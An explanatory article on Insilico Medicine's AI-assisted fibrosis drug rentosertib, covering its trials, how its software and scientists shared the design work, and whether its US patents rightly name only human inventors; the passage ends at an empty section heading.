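# Insilico's AI-designed drug and the human inventors named on its patent

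## The drug, the patent and the question raised in August 2026

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, says the drug came from generative AI, software that learns from existing examples and then produces new ones, in this case chemical structures. MIT Technology Review's *When AI designs a drug, who gets the credit?* (21 August 2026) pointed out a mismatch between the company's press release and its patent. The press release called the molecule "discovered by" Insilico's generative AI platform. The patent on the new structure names five people as inventors, including the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, and does not mention AI, according to Le Fil IA's *Quand une IA conçoit un médicament, à qui revient le mérite ?* (2026), a French summary of the article.

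Insilico has described the software's role in different ways. Insilico Medicine's *First end-to-end generative AI-assisted drug* (2025), a March release about the drug's new generic name, describes both the compound and the protein it acts on as "discovered using generative AI". In July 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) wrote "discovered and designed through" its software platform, Pharma.AI. "By" makes the software the discoverer, while "using" and "through" allow for a person having made the discovery with its help. Press officers probably don't choose prepositions with this distinction in mind, but it matters to patent lawyers because the US statute defines joint inventors as the individuals who together "invented or discovered" the subject matter. The law firm Steptoe, which has compared Insilico's publicity with its patents, notes that a challenger could build a case from the company's own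 account.

MIT Technology Review asked two lawyers about the issue. Sarah Korman, a patent specialist who became head of legal affairs at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's AI drug-discovery subsidiary, took the practical view that without a human inventor there is no invention and no patent. Ryan Abbott, of the firm Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan, had argued in court that an AI system called DABUS was the sole inventor of a food container. He lost in 2022, when a US appeals court ruled that only humans can be inventors. Abbott worries that courts could strike down patents if the people listed turn out not to be the real inventors, and that the risk is greater where AI did the decisive work. He also said that denying AI-generated inventions all protection would slow the search for new treatments, contrary to the constitutional purpose of encouraging innovation.

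According to Le Fil IA's summary of the article, the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidelines under President Biden to help applicants work out whether people who had worked with an AI system qualified as inventors. Under President Trump, it adopted a simpler approach that treats AI as a tool, much like a calculator, which applicants need not mention. The summary also describes a similar dispute over copyright. The US Copyright Office refuses rights in images and text that AI generated, which worries the film industry's trade association. Companies such as Insilico keep people involved in the decisions so that their patents will be valid.

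A patent of this kind is not unusual. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* reports that companies have been filing patents on AI-assisted discoveries and listing the human scientists as inventors. Rentosertib is a better test case than most because Insilico has credited its software so publicly, published the discovery in scientific journals in some detail, and taken its drug further in development than almost anyone else in the field.

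### The company, the disease and the drug

Insilico, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, has been building its software since 2014. *Insilico Medicine* (2025), a post on the patent-law blog IPKat, ranked it among the companies furthest ahead with AI-designed drugs in clinical trials. By July 2026 it had nominated 31 molecules as candidates for development, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for testing in people. Rentosertib is the most advanced of these.

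Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue builds up and stiffens the lungs, making breathing steadily harder. About five million people worldwide have it, and they survive for three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account by the Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. Existing drugs such as nintedanib and pirfenidone slow the decline but do not stop or reverse it, and many patients give them up because of nausea, diarrhoea and the risk of liver damage.

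Rentosertib is a small molecule that patients take by mouth. It blocks TNIK, a kinase whose abnormal activity drives scarring. Kinases are enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Insilico credits its PandaOmics program with identifying TNIK as a target and its Chemistry42 program with generating the molecule. Earlier papers and trial records call the drug INS018_055 or ISM001-055.

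### What the trials have found so far

Drugs go through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides on them. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people. Rentosertib's Phase I trial had 78 healthy volunteers and found the drug safe and tolerable enough to continue, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, a 2024 paper by Insilico's scientists and their collaborators that also describes the drug's discovery. A separate Phase I trial in China gave comparable results.

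The evidence from patients comes from one small Phase IIa trial. Insilico Medicine announced the results in June 2025, when *Nature Medicine* published them. The trial enrolled 71 people with IPF at 22 sites in China. They were randomly assigned to four groups of about 18, which received a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was getting which treatment. Patients stayed on their standard medicines throughout, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, a survey of new IPF drugs.

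The trial met its main goal, which was safety. Side effects appeared at similar rates in all four groups. Most were mild or moderate, serious ones were rare, and all of them resolved once treatment stopped. The scoping review lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare events.

The result that drew attention was a secondary one, the change in forced vital capacity (FVC). FVC is the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, and it normally falls in IPF. After 12 weeks, it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of nearly 119 mL. Insilico describes the effect as dose-dependent. Blood tests were consistent with the FVC result, as several proteins associated with scarring fell at the high dose and an anti-inflammatory one rose.

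That result is encouraging, but it comes from a group of 18 people, and FVC readings are noisy. Two patients, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, and the researchers ran an extra analysis without them. In a group of 18, a single error of that size moves the average by more than 30 mL. Zuojun Xu of Peking Union, who led the trial, said the groups were relatively small and larger studies would have to validate the findings.

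In September 2026, news outlets reported a second analysis of the same trial, but for now it adds little to the case for the drug. Researchers tested samples from 42 of the participants with six "aging clocks", models that use blood proteins to estimate biological age or risk of death. TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026) reported that after four weeks, patients on 60 mg a day looked roughly 2.7 to 3.5 years younger on four of the clocks, while the two that estimate mortality showed no significant change at that dose. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate an effect on aging from an improvement in the lungs.

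Phase III, the large trial on which approval usually depends, is under way. Insilico announced its start on 7 July 2026 and reported the first dose to a patient on 9 September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company plans to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and give them rentosertib or placebo once a day for 52 weeks. According to GeneOnline, a biotechnology news site, the main measure is the yearly rate of decline in FVC, so this time the trial's success depends on lung function. The scoping review also lists a 60-patient Phase IIa trial planned for the United States.

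As of December 2026, rentosertib is unapproved and in its final phase of testing. The first patient will not complete the trial's 52 weeks before September 2027, so full results are at least a year away. Rentosertib will not be China's first original drug approved after AI-assisted development. Guangming Daily's *AI制药能改变创新药“三个十定律”吗* (2026) says that was a medicine from Westlake University and its partners, which China approved in September 2026.

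### Inventors, owners and authors

A patent is a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In most countries it lasts twenty years from the date of filing. It does not give its holder permission to sell the invention, so Insilico would still need a regulator's approval to sell rentosertib even if it held every patent on the drug. In exchange for the right, the applicant publishes a description good enough for a skilled person in the field to carry out the invention.

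The claims, the numbered sentences at the end of the patent, determine how far the right reaches. A claim can cover a single molecule, a family of related molecules that share a general formula (a genus claim), or a method, such as treating a disease with the molecule. A competitor infringes by doing what a claim describes, regardless of what else is in the patent. Claims also determine who the inventors are, because, as Steptoe points out, US law assesses inventorship claim by claim. Anyone who contributed to at least one claim belongs on the patent, and no one else does, however long they worked on the project.

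In US law, an inventor is an individual who conceived at least part of what the patent claims, meaning they formed the idea of the invention in their mind. Skilled laboratory work on somebody else's idea does not count. The owner is whoever holds the rights, and for a drug this is nearly always a company, because scientists' employment contracts require them to sign their inventions over. On its web page *Rentosertib*, Insilico Medicine describes the drug as "wholly-owned" and available for licensing. The right to sue a copier or sell permission to make the drug therefore belongs to the owner, not to the five people named on the patent.

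Journals set the rules for scientific authorship, which cover a much wider range of work than the rules for inventorship do. Xu is first author of the *Nature Medicine* paper for running the trial and reporting the results. Testing a finished molecule in patients does not make a doctor an inventor of that molecule, however much the drug's future depends on the test. If a journal lists the wrong authors, it can publish a correction, and the findings stand. A patent that names the wrong inventors can also be corrected, but if there is no lawful way to correct it, the patent is invalid.

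The question in the magazine's headline combines several questions. Insilico can credit its software as much as it likes in a press release without making it an inventor, an owner or an author. That credit becomes a problem only if somebody uses it as evidence about who conceived the invention claimed in the patent.

### Why the patent on the molecule matters so much

Drug economics give somebody a reason to try. Bringing a new drug to market costs more than $2 billion on average and takes over 12 years, and almost 90% of the candidates that enter clinical trials never win approval, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* (Ramadurai and Banerjee, 2026). Copying a proven small molecule costs a tiny fraction of that. A patent keeps copies off the market while the company earns back its spending on the drug and on the ones that failed. When the patent expires, generic manufacturers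 enter the market and the price drops. The IPF drugs nintedanib and pirfenidone will soon become cheaper as their patents run out, according to *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* in Drug Discovery News. Lower prices will make them harder for a newcomer like rentosertib to displace.

Drug companies usually hold several patents on one product, covering tablets, manufacturing processes, doses and uses. A competitor can often work around those with a different tablet or synthesis route, but it cannot work around a claim to the molecule itself, because every copy of the drug contains it. Regulators also grant newly approved drugs a period of exclusivity that does not depend on patents, but it can end years before the patent on the molecule expires.

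Insilico also sells the rights to its drug candidates. In March 2026 the American drugmaker Eli Lilly took exclusive worldwide rights to certain candidates in a deal worth up to $2.75 billion, with $115 million up front and the rest dependent on progress in trials, approvals and sales. Teng and Wang (2026), in *当AI开始寻找新药*, report those terms and say that Insilico's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $106.3 million, 97% of it from discovering and developing drugs. A buyer in such a deal is paying largely for the right to exclude competitors, and will want to know whether that right would hold up in court. Isomorphic Labs' head of intellectual property believes that questions of inventorship could determine whether billion-dollar deals succeed or fail, as Woutersen (2025) reported in *Data and delivery*.

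*When AI drives discovery* (2026), by the law firm Sterne Kessler, opens with a hypothetical lawsuit. A generic manufacturer challenges a company's most important patent, which covers the molecule in its approved drug, in federal court. The manufacturer accepts that the molecule was new and that the patent describes how to make it. But it argues that no human invented the molecule, and that the company misled the USPTO by naming its chief executive and co-founders as inventors.

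## What the software did and what the scientists did

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, published in *Nature Biotechnology* in March 2024, gives the fullest account of how rentosertib was developed. Scientists used PandaOmics to find the target and Chemistry42 to design the molecule. In both steps, they framed the search and decided what to do with the results, while the software did most of the searching. The later work, from the first molecules that worked in the laboratory to the one that went into patients, is the hardest to reconstruct.

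### Finding the protein

Drug projects of this kind start with a target, a protein that contributes to the disease and that a drug could act on. Choosing the wrong target is expensive because researchers may not discover the mistake until the drug fails in patients years later.

PandaOmics ranks possible targets by scoring genes, each standing for the protein it encodes, on several kinds of evidence. For IPF, the team gave it 15 public datasets on gene activity, 11 from lung tissue and 4 from blood. The software combined these with maps of how genes and proteins interact, and with text from scientific publications, clinical trials and grant applications. *Hallmarks of aging-based dual-purpose disease and age-associated targets predicted using PandaOmics*, a 2022 study, put the software's full library at about 1.9 trillion data points from over 10 million samples, plus more than 40 million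 documents.

One score reflects how much a gene's activity changes in the disease. Another works backwards from the altered genes to the proteins that regulate them. A third uses random walks through a network that links genes to diseases, alternating between the two, to assign each gene and disease a vector. Genes score highly if their vectors point in nearly the same direction as the vector for IPF.

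A fourth method, matrix factorisation, is the one streaming services use to recommend films. It approximates a large, mostly empty table of known links between genes and diseases as the product of two much smaller tables. Multiplying the smaller tables fills the empty cells with scores for links that nobody has reported.

To test these methods, the team trained the models on data published before a cut-off date and checked whether they picked out proteins that drug companies later took up. This is a reasonable check, but it measures how well the models predict the industry's interest, and a protein that attracts a lot of interest can still turn out to be a poor target.

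The ranking also depended on the settings the team chose. In an email interview, *How Insilico Medicine’s AI identified a new IPF drug target* (Buntz, 2024), Zhavoronkov said the company wanted a protein involved in both fibrosis and aging, and gave priority to kinases because of their novelty and because small molecules can act on them. The team therefore ran PandaOmics with the "protein and receptor kinase" setting, which excluded every other type of protein, and switched on filters for novelty and for suitability as a drug target. TNIK, a kinase, came first among the top five candidates, but it would have been excluded if the team had chosen a different family of proteins.

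Biologists had already linked TNIK to several of the signalling pathways that drive scarring, and cancer researchers had developed molecules to block it. In a 2014 experiment, one of those molecules weakened a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells. PandaOmics picked out TNIK from evidence that was mostly public, and TNIK passed the novelty filter because nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF.

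Insilico's statement that "generative AI" discovered the target is therefore imprecise. PandaOmics includes generative language models, but here it was used to rank known genes, and the abstract of the Nature Biotechnology paper calls the approach "predictive".

The scientists then looked for further support in a separate dataset of individual lung cells. TNIK was more active in IPF patients than in healthy people in three cell types, including myofibroblasts, which lay down scar tissue. In a computer simulation, switching the gene off in those cells affected a pathway involved in fibrosis. These findings did not show that blocking TNIK would help a patient. Zhavoronkov told Buntz that the company decided to go ahead based on the AI analysis, although no one had yet tested the idea in IPF.

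### Setting the design problem

Chemistry42 can design molecules to fit a protein if it has the protein's three-dimensional structure. Cancer researchers had already published crystal structures of TNIK in 2016, showing two early inhibitors attached to the part of the protein that carries out its chemical reaction.

The team then chose to have the new molecule attach to the protein in the pocket that normally holds ATP, the molecule from which a kinase takes the phosphate groups it adds to other proteins. A drug that occupies this pocket keeps ATP out and so stops the kinase from working. The researchers call this a well-established strategy. Chemistry42 can also scan a protein and suggest pockets, according to Ivanenkov, Polykovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Chemistry42*, Insilico's technical description of the program, but the researchers write that they selected this one.

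They also set the pharmacophore, the pattern of features that a molecule must have in order to bind as intended. Theirs had two points:

- The molecule had to form a hydrogen bond, a weak attraction between molecules, with an amino acid called Cys108 in the hinge of the kinase.
- It had to place a water-repelling group in a cavity at the back of the pocket, near another amino acid, Met105.

The second requirement was meant to make the molecule selective. The cavity at the back varies more between kinases than the ATP pocket does, so a molecule that reaches into it is less likely to block other kinases.

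Both features appear in the finished drug. In the team's model of how rentosertib binds, an oxygen atom bonds with Cys108 and a ring carrying a fluorine atom sits deep in the back cavity. The two early inhibitors also bond with Cys108 but leave the cavity empty, and the researchers describe rentosertib's way of binding as unique among known TNIK inhibitors. So the feature that most distinguishes the drug from its predecessors matches something people specified in advance. The team predicted the binding position by computer rather than observing it in a crystal structure of rentosertib attached to the protein.

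The two points specify only an attachment at the hinge and a group at the back. They leave open how to connect these, which atoms to use and what else to add, so a huge number of structures could meet both requirements.

### Generating and scoring the molecules

Chemistry42 filled in the rest. For TNIK, it ran 30 generative models in parallel. Ivanenkov and colleagues describe a later version with more than 40, which represent molecules as strings of characters, graphs of atoms and bonds, or three-dimensional shapes. Using many models reduces dependence on the tendencies of any one.

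The program's models propose structures, and other parts of the program score them. The models then adjust to produce more structures like those that scored well, and the process repeats. This is reinforcement learning, the training of a model through rewards. In the TNIK run, the models also shared their structures and scores with one another, so a promising design from one could influence the rest.

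Some scores measured how well a molecule fitted the chosen pocket and matched the pharmacophore. The program also penalised molecules that fell outside set ranges for properties such as weight and number of rotatable bonds, or that would be difficult to make. The version that Ivanenkov and colleagues describe has over 460 rules for rejecting structures that are likely to be unstable, reactive or toxic. It judges how easily chemists could make a molecule by breaking the structure into pieces and checking them against about 200,000 commonly used building blocks.

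A person starts the run by uploading the protein structure, setting the permitted ranges and choosing how much weight to give each score. The program can also configure these settings automatically. It then runs without step-by-step direction, usually reaches a stable set of results after 72 hours, and ranks its output.

The effect of the operator's skill is hard to judge from the outside, but Ivanenkov and colleagues roughly estimate that a "mediocre user" gets one to five new molecules worth making from a first run, while an advanced user gets 10 to 20. Both sides of the credit dispute could use that estimate, since expertise improves the yield considerably but even a mediocre user can get a new molecule worth making. Insilico sells access to Chemistry42, so its scientists had a commercial reason to present the program as both powerful and easy to use.

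### From the first molecules to rentosertib

The researchers chose which structures to make, judging them on novelty, ease of synthesis and medicinal chemistry properties. Laboratories then made the compounds and measured how strongly they blocked TNIK. Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, told Buntz that the company synthesised and tested fewer than 80 molecules to find its lead compound. The main text of the *Nature Biotechnology* paper gives no number, so this figure is based on his statement.

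The first rounds produced a series of molecules that bound TNIK strongly, at nanomolar concentrations (billionths of a mole per litre), but they would have made poor drugs. Liver preparations from humans and mice broke them down quickly, they interfered with the liver enzymes that process many other medicines, and they barely dissolved. The team moved on to lead optimisation, in which drug developers modify a promising molecule to remove its faults, and this produced rentosertib.

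Published accounts differ on how much the software did. Insilico's post about the Phase IIa trial, *AI Meets IPF*, describes the target and the drug design as "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence". Stepan and Meanwell's (2024) summary for the chemistry journal *Synfacts*, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify TRAF2- and NCK-Interacting Kinase*, is more modest. It credits Chemistry42 with identifying precursors of rentosertib, which were then optimised.

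The Nature Biotechnology paper supports Stepan and Meanwell. Chemistry42 generated the early molecules, but these had serious faults, and rentosertib is an optimised successor to them, not simply the top result of the first run. The paper's wording probably contributed to the confusion. The abstract says the team "generated" rentosertib using AI-driven methods, while the introduction says more cautiously that the platform "assisted in developing" it.

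It is less clear who or what did the optimising, because the main text credits neither a chemist nor a program. Zhavoronkov told Buntz that "we optimized" some of the properties that had caused trouble. This suggests that people led the work, but "we" could easily include people using Chemistry42. The program has an optimisation mode in which the user fixes part of a molecule and the program varies the rest. Ivanenkov and colleagues report that Insilico used this kind of workflow in a project on a different kinase, CDK20.

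Scientists most likely ran the optimisation with the software's help. Laboratory tests revealed the faults, and the team decided to prioritise fixing them. The program may have proposed some or all of the new structures. The main text does not identify who or what first proposed the exact structure of rentosertib, the most important fact for deciding who conceived the molecule. The paper's statement of author contributions doesn't identify this either. It credits Zhavoronkov and Feng Ren, the first author, with conceiving the study, and lists the others under broad headings such as data analysis and the design of laboratory tests.

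Once the scientists had rentosertib, they tested it far more widely. A screen against 430 kinases measured its selectivity, and follow-up tests on the 42 most affected showed that it blocked TNIK at a lower concentration than any of the others. In mice with damaged lungs, the lowest dose cut the scarred area by more than half and the two higher doses by more than three-quarters. Contract laboratories in several countries carried out much of this work. The software had not shown that the drug was worth giving to people, and doing so required experiments.

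Insilico took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to nominating rentosertib as a candidate for formal preclinical development. *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years from the start of a project to a candidate, and says Insilico has since cut its own average to 13 months. These are the company's own comparisons, and they don't show how much of the time saved came from the software rather than from management, outsourcing or the choice of an accessible target.

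### The company lawyer's account

Joanna Wang, Insilico's general counsel, makes the most detailed argument for the importance of the human role. *Navigating the USPTO's AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery* (Wang, 2025) responds to the Biden-era USPTO guidance of February 2024 and uses rentosertib as an example. Wang has an interest in the conclusion because the company's patents depend on human inventors. Her account may still be right, but her interest is a reason to compare it with the scientific record.

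Wang writes that Chemistry42 explored millions of potential structures and returned a diverse set of candidates, and that choosing among them took "significant human expertise". In such projects generally, she says, a program may return hundreds of candidates, and scientists may have to change the settings and rerun it several times. They do not simply take the highest-scoring molecule. Some desirable properties conflict with others, so someone has to decide what to give up.

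The *Nature Biotechnology* paper confirms that the team chose the pocket, the pharmacophore and the compounds to make, but it is less helpful on the details. Wang says that chemists, biologists and data scientists "typically" settle on a pharmacophore in group discussions, but that may not be what happened with TNIK. She also speaks only generally about repeated runs, without saying how many the team needed for rentosertib.

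Wang also gets the timeline wrong. She says that Insilico designed and synthesised a new drug candidate for IPF in 46 days, but the full programme that led to rentosertib took 18 months. The 46-day figure probably comes from an earlier Insilico project on a kinase called DDR1, in which the company showed how quickly its software could generate working molecules.

Records made at the time would be better evidence than a later description. Wang says that Insilico has a process for keeping detailed logs or memos of each person's decisions and insights, to show what every named inventor contributed. She does not say when this began. The first volunteer in rentosertib's Phase I trial in New Zealand received a dose in February 2022, two years before the guidance she was discussing, so the design work was finished well before then. If the company kept good notes during that work, those notes could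 show who proposed the final structure.

The company's publicity gives the software more credit. *AI Meets IPF* quotes Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, who said that rentosertib could become the first drug on the market "conceived by AI". He was presumably using "conceived" in its everyday sense, not its legal one. Wang, who argues that the developers of AI models deserve more recognition, cites industry experts who say that generative systems "create and invent". But she also writes in the same article that AI platforms cannot yet produce a safe and effective compound without human intervention.

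These statements are compatible if the software produced new structures and people decided which ones to pursue. The published record supports that division of labour for most of the project, with lead optimisation as the main gap.

| Step | What the software contributed | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the search for a target | Offered settings and filters | Chose fibrosis as the disease area, limited the search to kinases and asked for novelty |
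| Choosing the target | PandaOmics combined the evidence and ranked TNIK first | Checked the evidence and decided to pursue TNIK |
| Setting the design problem | Provided the means to specify a pocket and required features | Chose the ATP pocket and the two-point pharmacophore |
| Generating molecules | Chemistry42 ran 30 models, scored their structures and fed the scores back | Configured the run |
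| Choosing what to make | Scored the structures | Selected compounds; fewer than 80 synthesised and tested in all, according to Zhavoronkov |
| Making and testing the compounds | No reported role | Made the compounds, measured their effects and found the faults in the early ones |
| Optimising the lead | May have proposed new structures; the paper's main text does not specify | Decided which faults to fix and ran the work that led to rentosertib |
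| Testing rentosertib | Predicted how it binds to TNIK | Tested it on kinases, cells and animals, and then in human trials |

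## What the patents claim, whom they name and why they can omit AI

Insilico has at least four US patents that bear on rentosertib, and commentators have not all discussed the same ones. IPKat matches the drug to a claim in US patent 11,530,197. Steptoe discusses two patents on the drug, 11,795,160 and 11,739,078, and does not mention the one IPKat found. Both are right about the patents they discuss. Patent lawyers usually refer to a US patent by its last three digits, so these are the '197, '160 and '078 patents.

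The patents belong to two families, each a group of applications, often in several countries, that trace back to the same first filing. The '160 and '078 patents trace back to a filing in February 2019 and claim a broad class of molecules and ways of using them. The '197 patent traces back to a filing in February 2021 and claims rentosertib individually.

### The 2021 family and Compound 112

Claim 5 of the '197 patent covers a structure that the patent calls Compound 112. IPKat says this "appears to correspond" to INS018_055, the drug's old code name. *INS018 055*, a data sheet from the chemical supplier TargetMol, equates the drug with Compound 112 and gives its formula as C₂₇H₃₀FN₇O. *TNIK&MAP4K4-IN-2*, from another supplier, MedChemExpress, lists a Compound 112 with the same formula and cites the international application in the '197 patent's family. Suppliers probably compile these sheets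 from the patents and papers, so they are not fully independent evidence, but the identification looks safe.

The patent gives a detailed recipe for making Compound 112. According to IPKat, tests on the patent's compounds measured how stable they were in human liver preparations, how strongly they blocked TNIK and a second kinase, MAP4K4, and how they performed in cells and in animals with scarred lungs or skin. Compound 112 did well on liver stability and on blocking TNIK. Claim 5 would apply regardless of which kinase turned out to matter or which disease a competitor's product treated.

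The European Patent Office's *Analogs for the treatment of disease* (2024), a database record of this patent family, gives the dates. Insilico filed an international application on 24 February 2021 and a second in December of that year. It filed the US applications on 23 February 2022, the month volunteers began taking rentosertib in the Phase I trial in New Zealand. The USPTO granted the '197 patent and a companion with the same title, 11,530,199, on 20 December 2022, only ten months after filing. Insilico has also applied in Europe, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Taiwan.

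### The 2019 family

The older patent family began with a US provisional application on 22 February 2019. A provisional application secures a filing date, and the USPTO does not examine it. Applicants then have a year to file a full application. Insilico filed two on 20 February 2020, one for compounds and one for methods of using them.

The application *Methods of inhibiting kinases* (Aliper, Aladinskiy and Zavoronkovs, 2020), published as US 2020/0270231, became the '078 patent on 29 August 2023. The European Patent Office's record of the older family, *Kinase inhibitors* (2021), lists the application and the patent side by side, and both have the same title. The companion application on compounds became the '160 patent on 24 October 2023. Trea, a patent database, also lists a later patent called "Methods of inhibiting kinases", number 12,227,493, which the USPTO granted in February 2025.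 It probably continues the same line.

The 2020 methods application describes bringing TNIK or MAP4K4 into contact with a compound of "Formula A", a template for molecules with four ring systems joined in a particular arrangement, plus a side group and optional attachments. Some of the rings must contain an atom other than carbon, such as nitrogen or oxygen. The '160 patent claims compounds built on the same kind of template, so its claim is a genus claim.

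A template like this covers many molecules. Trea's *Kinase inhibitors* (2023), which reproduces the text of the '160 patent, shows the options listed in the narrower claims. One claim lists about 18 side groups, and others list 25 attachments at each of two positions. Taking one item from each list gives roughly 10,000 combinations, not counting the choice of rings or where on a ring an attachment sits. Nobody made and tested all of these, and patent law does not require it.

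Steptoe says that both the '160 genus and the similar one in the '078 patent include rentosertib. But the '160 patent does not claim the drug by name. Its claims name nearly 70 molecules, none of which is called Compound 112 or has the formula C₂₇H₃₀FN₇O. The nearest is Compound C-5. Counting the atoms in its chemical name gives C₂₇H₂₉ClFN₇O, which is rentosertib's formula with one hydrogen replaced by chlorine. The two molecules could differ in other ways, because a formula does not show how the atoms are arranged, but Insilico was evidently working on molecules similar to rentosertib in this family.

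An owner can hold a patent on a genus and a later one on a single member of it, if that member was new and not obvious when the owner filed the later application. Having both helps Insilico because a generic manufacturer would have to defeat or outlast each one, and the later one lasts longer. Patents in the 2019 family ordinarily expire in February 2040, twenty years after the full applications were filed. The '197 patent should last until at least February 2041. US law also allows the owner to extend one patent on a new drug by up to five years, to make up for time spent in trials and regulatory review.

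Steptoe imagines a challenger who argues that AI conceived "at least the claimed molecule (rentosertib)". That argument fits the '197 patent better than the two patents Steptoe discusses, because its claim 5 covers one structure and the dispute would be about who or what came up with it. A dispute over a genus claim would be about who came up with the template.

### How the filing dates fit the published timeline

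The *Nature Biotechnology* paper reports about 18 months from finding the target to nominating rentosertib for preclinical development. The 2019 provisional application complicates that account. It probably already concerned TNIK inhibitors, because both 2020 applications rely on its date. If so, Insilico had molecules against TNIK in February 2019. Eighteen months from then is August 2020, six months before the first filing in the family that claims Compound 112.

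The filing dates are consistent with two explanations. The company may have chosen its candidate by August 2020 and filed a patent application for it the following February. Or the 18 months may have begun later, when Insilico took up TNIK as a target for IPF after already working on molecules that block it.

The 2020 methods application is some evidence that Insilico was not thinking only about idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Its background section describes TNIK as an attractive target in colorectal cancer. It mentions fibrosis more briefly, in connection with a process in which cells detach from their neighbours and become mobile, which contributes to both the spread of cancer and scarring. The '160 patent names IPF under the first entry in a long list of scarring diseases that also includes frozen shoulder. Applicants tend to list every use they can think of, so this position is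 only weak evidence that IPF was the priority.

It is also unclear which software, if any, produced the molecules in the older family. Insilico introduced generative AI for designing molecules in 2016, according to IPKat. It applied to register Chemistry42 as a US trademark in August 2020, after it had filed the patent applications, though companies often use software for years before registering its name. US law bars applicants from adding new matter to an application after filing, so the description of C-5 should date from February 2020 at the latest. If a chemist drew that molecule, the company would have good evidence of a person's thinking shortly before rentosertib. If a program generated it, the same uncertainty would apply to the work done a year earlier.

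### Whom the patents name

The front page of the 2020 methods application lists three inventors: Aleksandr Aliper and Vladimir Aladinskiy, both of Moscow, and Aleksandrs Zavoronkovs of Hong Kong. Zavoronkovs is how the patents spell the surname of Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov. The applicant is a separate company, Insilico Medicine IP Limited.

The five inventors in the press reports must therefore come from another patent, most likely the '197 patent. MIT Technology Review was writing about the patent on the drug's new structure, which the '197 patent claims individually. Zavoronkovs is its first-named inventor, and Trea's *Andrey Kukharenko*, a page listing that inventor's patents, includes it. Both inventors are also named on the '199 patent, so the match depends on what the '197 patent claims rather than on their names.

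| US patent | Earliest filing | Granted | What it covers | Inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,530,197 | 24 February 2021 | 20 December 2022 | Compounds; claim 5 is Compound 112 | Zavoronkovs (first-named), Kukharenko and others; probably the patent with five names |
| 11,530,199 | 24 February 2021 | 20 December 2022 | Part of the same family of TNIK and MAP4K4 inhibitors | Zavoronkovs (first-named) and Kukharenko among them |
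| 11,739,078 | 22 February 2019 | 29 August 2023 | Methods of inhibiting a kinase with a genus of compounds | Aliper, Aladinskiy and Zavoronkovs on the application |
| 11,795,160 | 22 February 2019 | 24 October 2023 | A genus of compounds, with nearly 70 named | Aliper (first-named) |

One company's patents can legitimately name different inventors. A chemist who contributed only to Compound 112 would belong on the '197 patent and not on the older ones. The list on an application can also change before grant if the applicant drops or amends the claims that a person contributed to. The order of the names has no legal effect, so Zhavoronkov being listed first on the 2021 family does not mean that he contributed most.

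### What the patents say about AI

The background, summary and claims of the '160 patent do not mention AI, machine learning, PandaOmics or Chemistry42. They describe what TNIK does in the body, why blocking it might help, and which molecules would block it. The front page of the companion application does not refer to computers except in the applicant's name, Insilico, which echoes "in silico", a term for work done by computer simulation.

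Similarly, IPKat notes that the '197 patent's examples explain at length how to make and test the compounds, but not the strategy or screening that led to them. IPKat contrasts this with the *Nature Biotechnology* paper, which appeared in March 2024, after the USPTO had granted all four patents in the table. Someone who read only the patents would learn how to make rentosertib, but not that a company famous for its AI had designed it.

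Insilico takes what IPKat calls a dual approach, patenting both its software, as in US 11,403,521, and its drug candidates. It has to describe the AI in the software patents because the AI is the invention.

### Why a patent can leave out how the invention was found

Section 112 of the US patent statute requires the description to explain how to make and use the invention and to show that the inventors possessed it. For a molecule, "how to make" means the chemical synthesis. To produce Compound 112, a chemist needs to know the starting materials, reactions and conditions, but not that 30 generative models were used to propose structures.

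The same section requires inventors to disclose the "best mode", the best way they know of carrying out the invention. This requirement covers how to make and use the claimed molecule, so it doesn't require them to disclose Chemistry42, which was used to search for it. Since 2011, leaving out the best mode has not been a ground for invalidating a US patent.

Section 103 denies a patent on anything that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, but it also provides that patentability "shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made". Congress added that language in 1952 to end a test the Supreme Court had applied in 1941, which required an invention to show a "flash of creative genius". A molecule that a chemist finds by accident, or by screening a million candidates, is therefore as patentable as one that comes from a brilliant insight.

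That sentence helps Insilico by preventing a challenger from arguing that rentosertib deserves no patent because a machine made it easy to find. But the patent must still meet the separate requirement to name the people who invented the drug. Even an accidental discovery has a human discoverer, and when Congress wrote the sentence, it had no reason to imagine a discovery without one.

Broad claims can make the method of discovery relevant again. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down claims to a class of antibodies that Amgen had defined by what they did. Amgen had disclosed 26 examples and a procedure for finding more, which the court regarded as little better than telling other scientists to do the research themselves. Insilico's genus is easier to defend because a formula defines it, so a chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs. But if a challenger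 showed that many of the molecules it covers could not be made or did not work without a long search, the company would need to show that the patent gives enough guidance. Claim 5 of the '197 patent avoids this problem because it covers one molecule and the patent describes how to make it.

### Whether Insilico should have said more

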